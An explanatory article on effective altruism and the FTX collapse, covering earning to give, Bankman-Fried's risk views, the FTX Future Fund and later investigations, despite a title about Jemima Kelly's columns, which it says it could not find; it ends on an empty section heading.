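# Jemima Kelly's Financial Times columns on effective altruism after the collapse of FTX

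## The collapse of FTX and what Kelly wrote about it

Jemima Kelly is a Financial Times columnist and a long-standing critic of cryptocurrency. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good for others. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the movement's richest backers. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. In the months between, commentators who had paid little attention to effective altruism began to ask what part its ideas had played.

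### Kelly's record on crypto

Kelly worked on the markets desk at Reuters from 2013 to 2018, writing mainly about foreign exchange and bitcoin. She then moved to the Financial Times and, according to *Jemima Kelly*, a speaker's page for the HowTheLightGetsIn festival, made her name at FT Alphaville, the paper's markets and finance blog. Her column now covers society, politics and ideas, with crypto as one subject among many. She also writes a quarterly column called "Adventures in Woo Woo".

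The Financial Times' *Coming soon*, a trailer for the podcast series "A Sceptic's Guide to Crypto", introduces Kelly as an "avowed crypto sceptic". She presented the series, made after the crypto crash of 2022, and interviewed critics, converts and committed believers about whether the technology had a future.

Bitcoin "maximalists" hold that bitcoin is sound and that the thousands of other coins are not. Kelly rejects this distinction, according to Business2Community, a website that attacked her for it. In the site's paraphrase, she thinks the incentives in bitcoin are the same as in the rest of the industry. The site replies, among other things, that bitcoin very rarely undergoes a "hard fork", a change of rules that can split a currency in two. An opponent's paraphrase is weak evidence of her view, though this one fits the rest of her record. In October 2025, three years after FTX failed,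 Tax Research UK's *Crypto's murky core* (2025) praised an FT Alphaville article of hers for having "captured the essence of the crypto world" in a few sentences.

A search for columns by Kelly on effective altruism found none, not even a headline or a date. Such columns may well exist, but it is unclear how many there are, what prompted them or what they argue. Her views on crypto don't show what she thinks of the movement, since a writer can consider bitcoin worthless without objecting to people who give a tenth of their salary to buy mosquito nets.

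The following criticisms of effective altruism come from writers other than Kelly. Malik (2023) questioned the morality of getting rich in order to give to the poor in *Ineffective Altruism*, which first ran as an Observer column. Táíwò and Stein warned in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* that without a change of course the movement would end up as "a lab and playground for wealthy donors". The Canadian public-policy scholar Carmichael (2023) reduced the main criticisms to seven in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, the first being that the movement's narrow ethics encourages people to pursue good ends by harmful means. At the Financial Times, Martin Sandbu asked at the end of 2023 whether effective altruism could survive Bankman-Fried's fall.

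### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is both a field of research into how a given sum of money or time can do the most good and a community of people who try to act on the findings. The movement grew from groups in the United States and Oxford. In the United States, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left an investment firm in 2007 to found GiveWell, which looks for the charities that achieve most per dollar. At Oxford in 2009, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. It began with 23 members and had more than 8,200 by the time Carmichael wrote. In 2011 MacAskill and a fellow student, Ben Todd, added a careers service called 80,000 Hours, after the length of a working life. Later that year the people behind the two Oxford organisations placed them under one charity,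 the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the movement took its name from the charity.

Much of the moral argument for effective altruism goes back to an essay that the philosopher Peter Singer wrote during the Bangladesh famine and published in 1972. Singer argued that misery from lack of food, shelter or medical care is bad, and that if people can prevent something bad without giving up anything as important, it is wrong for them not to. Because giving money can relieve such misery at no comparable sacrifice, he concluded that people who could give and do not are doing something wrong. The argument applies however far away the sufferer lives, and effective altruists have extended that impartiality to animals and to people not yet born.

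The argument fits utilitarianism, the view that acts are right insofar as they promote total well-being. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, which holds that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. Rival theories judge acts by whether they respect duties and rights, or by the character of the person acting. Carmichael does not equate the movement with utilitarianism, noting that effective altruists also recognise side constraints such as "do no harm". How much weight those constraints carry when a great deal of good is at stake became a contentious question after FTX collapsed.

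Effective altruists compare causes on three scales. Importance is how many individuals would benefit, by how much and for how long. Neglectedness is how much new money would add to what others already spend. Tractability is how easily anyone can make progress and detect it. Because the results lie in the future, they compare expected values, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. A programme with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as a programme certain to save 100.

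The method favours work that can be counted, and for years that meant health programmes in poor countries. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026), a sympathetic account by someone who attended the movement's 2017 conference in California, cites GiveWell's estimate that this work has saved about 340,000 lives, most of them young children's. The charities hand out bednets, malaria medicine and vitamin A, and pay families to have their babies vaccinated. The estimate comes from an organisation that directs the money, but the work it describes is very different from running a crypto exchange in the Bahamas. Olvera complains that the public now judges the movement by its loudest minority.

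### Earning to give

Earning to give means choosing a highly paid career in order to donate much of the income. A graduate who joins a charity contributes one person's work, but one who becomes a trader and gives away half of a large salary may pay for several people's work, and can redirect the money whenever a better use turns up. MacAskill wrote, in a passage Malik quotes, that each of us could save hundreds of lives by "making as much money as we can and donating to the best causes". On this view, finance was an ethical career, though few people recognised it as one. MacAskill did not get rich himself, and by Malik's account he lives on £26,000 a year and gives away the rest.

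Bankman-Fried heard the argument from MacAskill in person. Táíwò and Stein place the meeting in Bankman-Fried's third year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Carmichael, MacAskill advised him that he would do more good in a well-paid finance job than by working directly for a charity. Bankman-Fried took the advice. After an internship in the summer of 2013 and a physics degree in 2014, he went to work full-time at Jane Street, a firm that trades with its own money, and donated around half of his salary. During those years he was close to a textbook case of earning to give, in an ordinary job.

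### From Alameda to FTX

In September 2017 Bankman-Fried left Jane Street, moved to Berkeley, California, and worked for a few weeks as director of development at the Centre for Effective Altruism. That November he and Tara Mac Aulay, who also worked there, founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, with money from the programmer Jaan Tallinn and the investor Luke Ding. Its early business was arbitrage, which means buying something in one market and selling it at a higher price in another. Bitcoin cost more in Japan than in the United States, and in January 2018 Bankman-Fried organised trades of up to $25 million a day to profit from the difference.

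FTX followed in 2019. Unlike a trading firm, an exchange holds cash and coins that customers deposit and expect to be able to withdraw. Bankman-Fried controlled both companies, owning about 90 per cent of Alameda by 2021, and Alameda traded on FTX. In September 2021 he moved the exchange's senior staff from Hong Kong to the Bahamas, whose regulators FTX found friendlier.

Bankman-Fried's fortune peaked above $25 billion, according to Carmichael. He promoted his companies to effective altruists as places to work, and he set up a foundation whose FTX Future Fund paid for projects meant to improve the far future. In June 2022 he signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to donate most of their wealth.

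### The run and the missing money

FTX collapsed in nine days. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that most of Alameda's holdings were in FTT, a token that FTX itself had issued. Alameda's apparent wealth therefore depended on confidence in FTX, its sister company, and if people lost that confidence, both companies would fail. Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, then announced that Binance would sell its own FTT. It had received $529 million worth in 2021, when it sold its stake in FTX. So few people traded the token that such a large sale was likely to sink the price.

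Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, as in a run on a bank. An honest bank can fail this way because it lends out deposits and cannot call in the loans overnight. An exchange that simply keeps its customers' assets should be able to return them, but FTX could not. On 8 November Zhao announced a non-binding agreement to buy FTX, and FTT lost 80 per cent of its value that day. Binance withdrew the next day, citing reports that FTX had mishandled customers' funds. On 11 November FTX, Alameda and more than 130 related entities filed for bankruptcy, and Bankman-Fried resigned.

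The money had gone to Alameda, a trading firm. Reuters reported, from anonymous sources, that Bankman-Fried had secretly transferred at least $4 billion from FTX to Alameda earlier in 2022, some of it customers' deposits. The Wall Street Journal's source said Alameda owed FTX about $10 billion, at a time when the exchange held $16 billion of customers' assets. Project Syndicate's *The Crypto Emperor’s New Clothes* put customers' losses at up to $8 billion, the figure most accounts of the collapse use. These figures measure different things (the amount transferred, the amount Alameda owed and the amount missing) and date from weeks when nobody outside the company had seen proper books.

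It was not clear whether FTX had kept proper accounts. John J. Ray III, who took over as chief executive, had spent five years recovering assets for the creditors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. In a sworn declaration on 17 November, Ray wrote that he had never in his career seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". He added that, according to the firm's records, Alameda had lent $1 billion to Bankman-Fried personally.

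### The criminal case

Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December 2022, the day before he was due to testify before a US House committee. Forbes obtained and published his prepared testimony, in which he said that FTX was solvent and that its general counsel had pressed him into declaring bankruptcy.

After his extradition to the United States, Bankman-Fried went on trial in the autumn of 2023, and in November the jury found him guilty on all seven counts. Two were for wire fraud, which is fraud committed by electronic communication. The other five were for conspiracy: two to commit wire fraud, and one each to commit securities fraud, commodities fraud and money laundering. On 28 March 2024 the court sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. He is serving the sentence in a federal prison at Lompoc, California.

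## Earning to give and whether good ends excuse fraud

The jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud without having to decide whether effective altruism played any part in it. Critics who saw a connection argued that earning to give draws people into harmful work, that it gives them an excuse for the harm, and that consequentialist reasoning led Bankman-Fried to steal. These claims need different evidence. Earning to give could lead many graduates into harmful but legal jobs without having caused any fraud at FTX. Consequentialist reasoning could also have led Bankman-Fried to steal even if almost everyone else who earns to give is honest. It is not known which of these claims Kelly would make.

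### The doctor and the banker

In *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion*, McBain (2023) retells MacAskill's case for earning to give, which starts with a talented student who could do almost any job. As a doctor in a poor country, the student might perform life-saving surgery ten times a week and save 500 lives a year. If he became a banker instead, he could donate enough to pay ten doctors, who at the same rate would save 5,000.

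The comparison also depends on what would happen if the student chose differently. If he turns down the hospital, it may hire another doctor who saves many of the same patients, so his own work adds fewer than 500 lives. The bank would also hire someone else, but that person probably wouldn't give away half the salary, so most of the good his donations do would not otherwise happen.

Because the banker's advantage is tenfold, the average banker would match the doctor's 500 lives even if only one in ten such bankers kept the promise to give. But the calculation assumes that hospitals don't employ more doctors because they lack money, and that banking does no harm.

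MacAskill made this case to Bankman-Fried after emailing him out of the blue. According to the London Review of Books' review of *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried, the email came at around the time Jane Street offered him an internship, so he may have been heading for finance anyway. A profile published by Sequoia Capital, an investor in FTX, gave MacAskill a bigger role. A reader's comment under MacAskill's *A personal statement on FTX* quoted the profile's account, in which the "earn-to-give logic was airtight" and Bankman-Fried saw it as applied utilitarianism. Sequoia had an interest in making Bankman-Fried look high-minded, so the scene may be partly salesmanship.

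MacAskill's advice did not include going into crypto, let alone using customers' deposits. But the argument for earning to give sets no point at which someone has earned enough. If each extra dollar does about as much good as the last, a trader who could found a billion-dollar company has a reason to leave his job and try.

### Whether high earners drift into harm

Long before FTX, critics worried about how such careers would affect the people in them. David Brooks argued in the New York Times in 2013 that people who enter finance for altruistic reasons may see their values erode over the years. Singer replied in his 2015 book *The Most Good You Can Do* with examples of people who had earned to give for years and kept their motivation. Those examples show that the erosion isn't inevitable, but not how common it is, because people who lose interest and stop giving are unlikely to appear in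 such a book.

The Critic's *The morality of altruism* suggests an explanation that behavioural economists call "moral licensing", in which people who have done something good may feel entitled to do something bad. The article compares them to dieters who order a low-calorie drink and then add a burger and fries. It also calls the duty to earn as much as possible "an enormously convenient conclusion" for people who can earn a lot, since they gain power and status even if they give most of the money away. Both ideas are plausible, but the writer admits not knowing why Bankman-Fried cut corners.

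The philosopher Leif Wenar argued more specifically in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (Wired, 2024) that someone who wants every moment to yield a profit will never spend money on "boring grown-up things like auditors and a chief financial officer". That fits the chaos Ray found at FTX. It is less convincing as an account of where earning to give leads, because a donor who hopes to give for decades has a strong interest in controls that help the firm survive.

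In Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), Dylan Matthews blamed the movement's culture rather than earning to give. He called that culture "deeply immature and myopic" and wanted it to become much more averse to risk. An effective altruist partly agreed in *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, writing that the movement tends to distrust established ways of running things, and that this distrust is healthy in moderation but at the extreme can produce a company with no financial oversight.

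80,000 Hours made the main changes to its advice years before FTX collapsed, so they cannot be a reply to Kelly or anyone else writing about FTX. In July 2015 it said that only a small proportion of people should earn to give over the long term. In 2017 Ben Todd, its co-founder, advised against careers that do significant direct harm, even where donations seem to outweigh it, because the harm may be hidden or hard to measure. The organisation has since put more emphasis on research, advocacy and policy work.

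Despite this shift, 80,000 Hours still presented Bankman-Fried as a model. According to its page on earning to give, quoted by the news site Coda Story, he put his net worth at about $10 billion and intended to donate almost all of it. On 11 November 2022, the day of the bankruptcy, 80,000 Hours added that it was "very concerned for the depositors". It warned in its general advice that harm can be hard to see, and this proved true of Bankman-Fried, its best-known example.

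### Replaceability

Coda Story objected that doing good depends on how people earn money as well as how they spend it. MacAskill had addressed that objection in a 2014 paper, *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. Replaceability is the argument that taking a harmful job changes little if someone else would have taken it anyway.

Suppose a job does $100,000 worth of harm a year whoever holds it, and an equally capable rival would take it if a graduate refused. If the graduate accepts and donates $100,000 that the rival would have kept, the harm is the same but a charity is $100,000 better off. On this reasoning, a large enough donation can justify a morally controversial career.

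In 2015, Singer tested the idea on a much harder case, a soldier who must choose between guarding a death camp and fighting at the front. If he chooses the front, he will probably die, and a sadist may replace him at the camp. Singer was describing what follows from consequentialism, and he added that people inside a harmful organisation can sometimes press it to change, or leave and expose it. Many readers will take the example as a reason to reject the premise. Someone who believes in moral constraints, rules that hold even when breaking them would do more good, can say that a person should not help run a death camp, whoever would take the post instead.

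The replaceability argument applies to some of what happened at FTX. If Bankman-Fried had never opened an exchange, many of his customers would probably have traded on Binance or another rival, and they would have lost money there when crypto prices fell in 2022. A programmer who joined FTX to build its website could also say that another programmer would have built it.

The diversion of deposits to Alameda is different, because nobody else would have taken that money if Bankman-Fried had not. Even on MacAskill's method, the customers' whole loss counts against him, since the right comparison is with an exchange that kept their assets. Malik argued that the same logic could excuse a scammer for giving more to charity than another scammer would have, but it could do so only if another scammer would otherwise have taken the same deposits.

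So replaceability does not justify the fraud, though a person could still misuse the argument. Founders can easily persuade themselves that a rival would do the same or worse, and few people can check. The accusation has continued since the trial. In December 2026, Fortune published *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026) under a photograph of Bankman-Fried.

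### Risky bets and stolen deposits

Fraud is different from recklessness, though many accounts of the collapse confuse the two. An investor who bets a fortune on a coin toss is reckless, but defrauds nobody if the money is their own or its owners agreed to the bet. A manager who secretly takes clients' money to invest has deceived them, even if the investment is safe and pays off. An anonymous effective altruist drew this distinction in *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime*, a post drafted in November 2022, arguing that the crucial issue was financial crime rather than bankruptcy, risky bets or bad management.

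Bankman-Fried's views on risk still matter because they help explain why he might have wanted the money. Lewis-Kraus (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, reports him saying more than once that concern for other people increased his appetite for financial risk. The argument for this is respectable. A second billion dollars adds little to one person's comfort but might buy nearly as many mosquito nets as the first, so someone who gives everything away has less reason to avoid risk than someone who wants a pleasant life.

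In December 2020 Bankman-Fried applied the idea on Twitter to a gambler with $100,000 who is offered a bet that pays 10,000 times the stake but wins only one time in ten. The Kelly criterion, a betting rule named after the scientist John Kelly, not the columnist, gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets. Here that stake is about $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would stake more like $50,000, because he valued money almost in proportion to the amount.

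In a podcast interview in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would repeatedly play, double or nothing, a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said yes, on conditions that included the second Earth being as valuable as the first. Cowen objected that this would almost certainly end with nothing left. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

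If the stake is money instead of worlds, each round raises the average outcome by 2 percent (0.51 × 2 = 1.02) but multiplies the chance of having anything left by 0.51.

| Rounds played | Average outcome, as a multiple of the stake | Chance of having anything left | Winnings if every round succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 times the stake |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.5% | 32 times |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 times |
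| 20 | 1.49 | 0.00014% | about 1 million times |

After ten rounds, about 839 players in every 840 have nothing, and the average has risen by 22 per cent only because the rare survivor holds 1,024 times the original stake. A risk-neutral person, who judges a bet only by its average outcome, should keep playing every round and will almost surely be ruined. Most people would take this as evidence against risk neutrality. Consequentialism does not require a person to keep playing, since a consequentialist can give extra weight to avoiding ruin.

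The bet involves theft when the money belongs to someone else. Suppose an exchange secretly stakes $100 of a customer's deposit at the same odds. If it wins, it returns the $100 and gives the $100 profit to charity. If it loses, the customer loses $100. If a dollar counts equally for the charity and the customer, the average gain is $51 minus $49, or $2. Any further damage from losing, such as panic among other customers, wipes out that gain if it exceeds about $4.

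But effective altruists think a dollar does far more good in the right charity than in a crypto trader's account. If it does ten times as much, the charity's side of the sum rises to $510 and the same secret bet looks excellent. The further damage from losing would then have to exceed $940 to make the bet a bad one. Someone who decides by calculation alone has to estimate how much harm a scandal would do, and has every incentive to make the estimate too low, whereas a rule against taking customers' money doesn't depend on that estimate.

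### The replies on ends and means

MacAskill published *A personal statement on FTX* in November 2022, before the facts were settled. He wrote that if senior people at FTX had deceived customers and misused their money, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He added that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose reasoning that the ends justify the means.

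He backed this up with earlier writing. In *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, he argued that calculations that seem to justify harm are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it leads to the best outcome. He also cited Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's guiding principles, and Holden Karnofsky's essay "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous".

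Truthdig's *The Grift Brothers* questions such statements, noting that the movement's leaders began declaring how much they had always valued integrity after a scandal that badly damaged their reputation. All four texts existed before FTX failed, which supports MacAskill, but they are weaker evidence of how the movement behaved. A warning in a book does not restrain a donor unless someone is prepared to question that donor or turn down the money. MacAskill conceded that he had thought worries about the misuse of effective altruist ideas "speculative and unlikely", and that he was probably wrong.

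MacAskill's answer also surprised people who saw effective altruism as applied consequentialism, as the Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* discusses. Only one of his two reasons is fully compatible with consequentialism. A consequentialist can accept that calculations in favour of harm usually go wrong, and can treat "do not steal" as a very reliable rule of thumb. But anyone who thinks stealing is wrong even when it would lead to the best outcome has rejected consequentialism, at least in part.

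Singer (2022), in *Has FTX Collapse Discredited Effective Altruism*, gave a more openly consequentialist reply, that "sometimes the end really does justify the means", though not in this case. The general claim is hard to deny, since most people would lie to a murderer about where a victim is hiding. But critics can fairly ask who should judge when such an exception applies, since at FTX that person was Bankman-Fried.

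Neither MacAskill nor Singer mentioned Kelly in his reply. MacAskill named no critic in his statement, and Singer responded to Sigal Samuel of Vox, who had asked whether Bankman-Fried thought the good his fortune would do outweighed the risk to his customers.

### Whether Bankman-Fried believed it

If Bankman-Fried was only pretending to be an altruist, effective altruism helped hide his motives for the fraud but was not one of them. The best-known evidence that he was pretending is an exchange of Twitter messages with the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, which Vox published on 16 November 2022. Headlines often presented it as a confession that his ethics were "mostly a front".

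Piper introduced the phrase "the ethics stuff" when she asked Bankman-Fried whether it was mostly a front. In the same message, she asked whether people simply like winners and hate losers. He said yes, then added that this wasn't all of it, "but it's a lot". Piper also reminded him that he had once told her not to do unethical things for the greater good, and he replied that this was not really true. In later interviews, he said he had meant the things companies do to look good, not his wish to do good.

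That explanation was convenient for him, but it fits the messages. So does the more troubling possibility that he was a sincere utilitarian who thought ordinary moral rules were for show, since he was clearest in disowning his earlier advice against doing wrong for a good cause.

Caroline Ellison's testimony against Bankman-Fried in October 2023 supports that reading. Ellison, who had run Alameda and pleaded guilty, told the court that he called himself a utilitarian and believed that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in utilitarianism. He had also told her that he would accept a coin toss that would destroy the world if he lost, as long as winning made the world more than twice as good. She said that working with him had made her more willing to lie and steal.

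Ellison hoped for a lighter sentence, which gave her a reason to blame Bankman-Fried. She had less reason to blame effective altruism, and she has stayed close to it. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, recently hired her "against considerable uproar". What she said about the coin toss also matches what Bankman-Fried had told Cowen in public.

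MacAskill has since pointed to research suggesting that few white-collar criminals weigh costs against benefits, and that most never think of what they are doing as fraud. If Bankman-Fried was like them, his moral theory may have mattered little when he moved the money. But part of Ellison's testimony makes it harder to believe that he was like them, because it indicates that he knew he was misleading a lender. She said that in June 2022 she prepared seven versions of Alameda's balance sheet at his direction, and that he chose to send the lender one that made the firm look safer than it was.

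Bankman-Fried's donations are weaker evidence of his sincerity than his promises. According to *Has FTX Debacle Discredited Effective Altruism* (2022), Common Dreams' reprint of Singer's article, his fund had distributed $132 million by June 2022, less than 1 per cent of his supposed wealth. But most of that wealth was in companies and tokens that he could not sell quickly, and a donor who expects his business to keep growing has a reason to wait.

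People who watched Sam Bankman-Fried closely tended to think his altruism was sincere. Oliver (2023), in *‘Sam? Are you there?!’*, a Financial Times magazine account of FTX's last hours, found him "wincingly earnest" on the subject. The law professor Michael Dorf concluded in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the thread that runs from effective altruism to libertarianism* (2023) that he was a genuine effective altruist who broke the law for altruistic ends. He was still weighing consequences in private after the collapse, when, according to MR Online, he wrote in his diary that he could probably never make his "lifetime impact net positive".

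## Effective altruism's reliance on crypto money

Effective altruism took Bankman-Fried's money, and he benefited from its good reputation. Critics saw that closeness as a failing in itself, whether or not he believed in the movement's ideas. This is the criticism one would most expect from a crypto sceptic like Kelly, but the known examples come from other writers, including Táíwò and Stein. The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, traced FTX money to institutions that MacAskill had founded or advised. Most of that money went to longtermists, who believe that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

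### What each side gained

The movement first supplied Bankman-Fried with people and start-up capital, and Alameda kept recruiting among effective altruists. *The good delusion* (2022), a magazine article published four days after the bankruptcy, follows Carla Zoe Cremer, a young German. Stern magazine had profiled her in 2017 under the headline "Why your banker can save more lives than your doctor". In 2018 she was invited to interview at Alameda.

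Bankman-Fried also gained a reputation for generosity. Customers hand their savings to an exchange, and few of them can inspect its books, but a founder who has promised to give nearly everything away seems to have no motive for stealing. He tried to brand himself as the world's "most generous billionaire", according to a photo caption in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* complains that he also used his philanthropy to justify living offshore, out of reach of American taxes, on the grounds that the government would only waste the money.

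MacAskill accepted part of this charge in his statement of November 2022. He wrote that FTX had a lot of goodwill, some of it from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting, and that he would be ashamed if that goodwill had "laundered fraud". It is hard to say how much the goodwill helped the fraud, because nobody has shown how many customers chose FTX for its founder's altruism. FTX also paid for celebrity advertisements and put its name on a basketball arena in Miami, which probably reached far more customers.

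### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund opened in late February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation, which got most of its money from Bankman-Fried. Its announcement listed a team of four, with Nick Beckstead as chief executive. The others were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill, who was an unpaid adviser.

The Future Fund's team spent quickly. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Staff chose 25 of these, worth $73 million. They funded another 69, worth about $26 million, from more than 1,700 applications to an open call. The remaining 168, worth $31 million, came through "regranting", in which the fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and let them propose recipients. The team checked each proposal for possible harms and conflicts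 of interest, usually within 72 hours. In one case it took less than 24 hours, which allowed a law student to go into biosecurity policy instead of joining a law firm.

The fund did not publish a list of its regrantors. When a reader asked for one, others replied that applicants would swamp the regrantors or tailor projects to their tastes. One defender of the secrecy conceded that it carried risks, including nepotism and "insufficient accountability".

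Much of the fund's money went to the movement's own institutions. "Effective Altruism" was the largest of its eleven categories, with $34 million, ahead of biological risks with $30 million and artificial intelligence with $20 million. The $34 million seems to leave out the biggest grant the team described, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, since the staff-chosen grants under "Other" consist of a single award of that size. Adding it brings the total for the movement's institutions to about $49 million, or 37 per cent of the fund's grants.

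| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $15 million | Its own grants for longtermist research and nuclear weapons policy |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | about $14 million | General support, including conferences, student groups and websites |
| Atlas Fellowship | $5 million | Scholarships and a summer programme for high school students |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $2 million | The LessWrong forum, conferences and office space |
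| Non-trivial Pursuits | $1 million | Helping students plan careers around pressing problems |
| Effective Ideas Blog Prize | $900,000 | Prizes for writing about effective altruism and longtermism |

Crary points out that MacAskill advised Longview and had helped found the Centre for Effective Altruism, so he sat on the team of a fund that was paying for his own organisations. Donors often fund groups they know, which is not corrupt in itself. But general support pays for staff and offices, and an organisation that depends on one donor for these has a good reason not to ask where the money comes from.

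Some causes also relied on crypto money less than others. None of the eleven categories covered global health or farm animals, so charities that hand out bednets had little to lose from the fund's collapse. Longtermists had another large donor besides Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had been funding longtermist work for years.

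Published totals for Bankman-Fried's giving differ, mostly because they count different things. The Future Fund's $132 million covers grants and investments up to June 2022. Beckstead and colleagues expected to make about $25 million more soon, which would bring the total to $157 million. The New Republic gives a similar figure of $160 million but describes it as "pledged", so it probably includes promises that FTX never paid. Quartz reports that the whole FTX Foundation claimed to have given away $140 million by October 2022. The Foundation had other programmes besides the Future Fund, so its total should be higher than the $160 million if both counted the same thing. It is lower, perhaps because it leaves out unpaid pledges.

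The team resigned on Thursday 10 November 2022, the day before the bankruptcy. Gizmodo quotes their resignation statement, which raised "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that had paid for the grants. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders but said they did not yet know what had happened. They also warned that many committed grants would go unpaid. The signatories included Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill, Ramakrishnan and Avital Balwit, a recent recruit.

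### The split at Alameda

The first reader to ask about earlier misconduct commented under that statement, relaying a claim by Kerry Vaughan, a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, that Bankman-Fried had behaved very unethically years before and that effective altruists had covered it up. This second-hand allegation proves little, but in March 2023 Time magazine published a much fuller account based on interviews with people who had been there.

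In early 2018, a few months after Alameda opened, the firm was losing money and its records were in disarray. Mac Aulay and other senior staff confronted Bankman-Fried and tried to buy him out. He refused, and they left, along with about half the employees. According to Time, some of them told leaders of the movement, including MacAskill and Beckstead, that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and negligent and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

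The people who complained in 2018 described a man who misled his colleagues and kept poor accounts. That was a good reason to ask who was checking his books before publicly praising him or joining his foundation. They could not have known that FTX, which did not open until 2019, would misuse its customers' deposits, and Time's sources did not claim to have foreseen a crime on that scale.

In an April 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill wrote that he had heard about the dispute only afterwards, from people who called Bankman-Fried reckless and uninterested in management. He took it for a quarrel over how to run a company. He was reassured partly because the investor most closely involved, whom he regarded as his most reliable source, had kept some money in Alameda and later invested in FTX. In hindsight, he thought the complaints foreshadowed what came later.

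This reasonably explains why he didn't suspect fraud, but it is less persuasive as a defence of how close the movement then became to Bankman-Fried. Investors can take a chance on a difficult founder because they can lose only their stake. But the movement was lending its reputation, and if the founder turned out to be dishonest, charities and customers who had never heard of the dispute would suffer.

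Professional investors with far more resources also missed the fraud, and Matthews accepted in Vox that there had been little reason at the time to think the money was ill-gotten, though he still wanted stronger safeguards. The comparison with investors only partly excuses the movement's leaders because, unlike most of FTX's later backers, they knew people who had quit Alameda.

### Investigations and repayment

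By 2022 the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours had taken the name Effective Ventures. Its British and American arms jointly hired the law firm Mintz to investigate their relationship with FTX. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the organisation, including its trustees, had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the full findings.

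The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) is the official account of the British arm. The Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened its inquiry on 19 December 2022, a month after Effective Ventures reported FTX's collapse as a serious incident. Two Effective Ventures trustees had held roles at FTX's charities, one as chief executive of the FTX Foundation and the other as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Commission found that it was not always clear whether they were acting for Effective Ventures or for the Foundation.

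The charity had rules for handling conflicts of interest, but it had not trained trustees or staff to recognise them. Until October 2022, a month before the bankruptcy, new trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts when they joined. The charity had no dedicated finance team until that year, and it had neglected its financial procedures as its income grew. But the Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts involving FTX's money, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

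Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the outcome as a finding of "no wrongdoing" and quoted the Commission's view that its trustees had "acted diligently and quickly". The Commission was praising what the trustees did after FTX failed. The weaknesses it listed date from the years when the charity was growing and taking FTX's money, the period the critics complain about.

Under settlements announced in December 2023, the British and American arms of Effective Ventures agreed to repay an amount equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. A bankrupt firm's estate can often recover gifts that the firm made while insolvent, even from people who took them in good faith, because the money should have gone to its creditors. This is called a clawback. The British arm had set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 that it held from FTX, and it returned $4,246,503. The much larger figure of $26.8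 million in the Protos article *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted 'diligently' after FTX collapse* is the total that FTX donated to both arms, most of which went to the American one.

Both trustees with connections to FTX resigned during the inquiry. Effective Ventures strengthened its finance and legal teams, then began turning its projects into independent organisations so that a scandal at one would not endanger the rest. MacAskill argued in 2023 that the movement should become more decentralised, and said he no longer wanted to be treated as its public face.

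Some effective altruists thought this was too little. One, in a post drafted in the month of the bankruptcy, called for "a large, long reckoning" with the ways the movement might have contributed to the crime. In April 2024 Rob Bensinger, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was still asking why nobody had carried out and published a proper investigation. Mintz had looked at what people at one organisation knew. It did not try to explain why the warnings of 2018 changed so little, or to establish who across the wider movement had heard them. The FTX estate was pursuing recipients of FTX money, and lawyers had advised people to keep quiet. Those obstacles explain a delay better than they explain the lack of a public inquiry after the settlements.

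### Anthropic's shares and Ellison's new job

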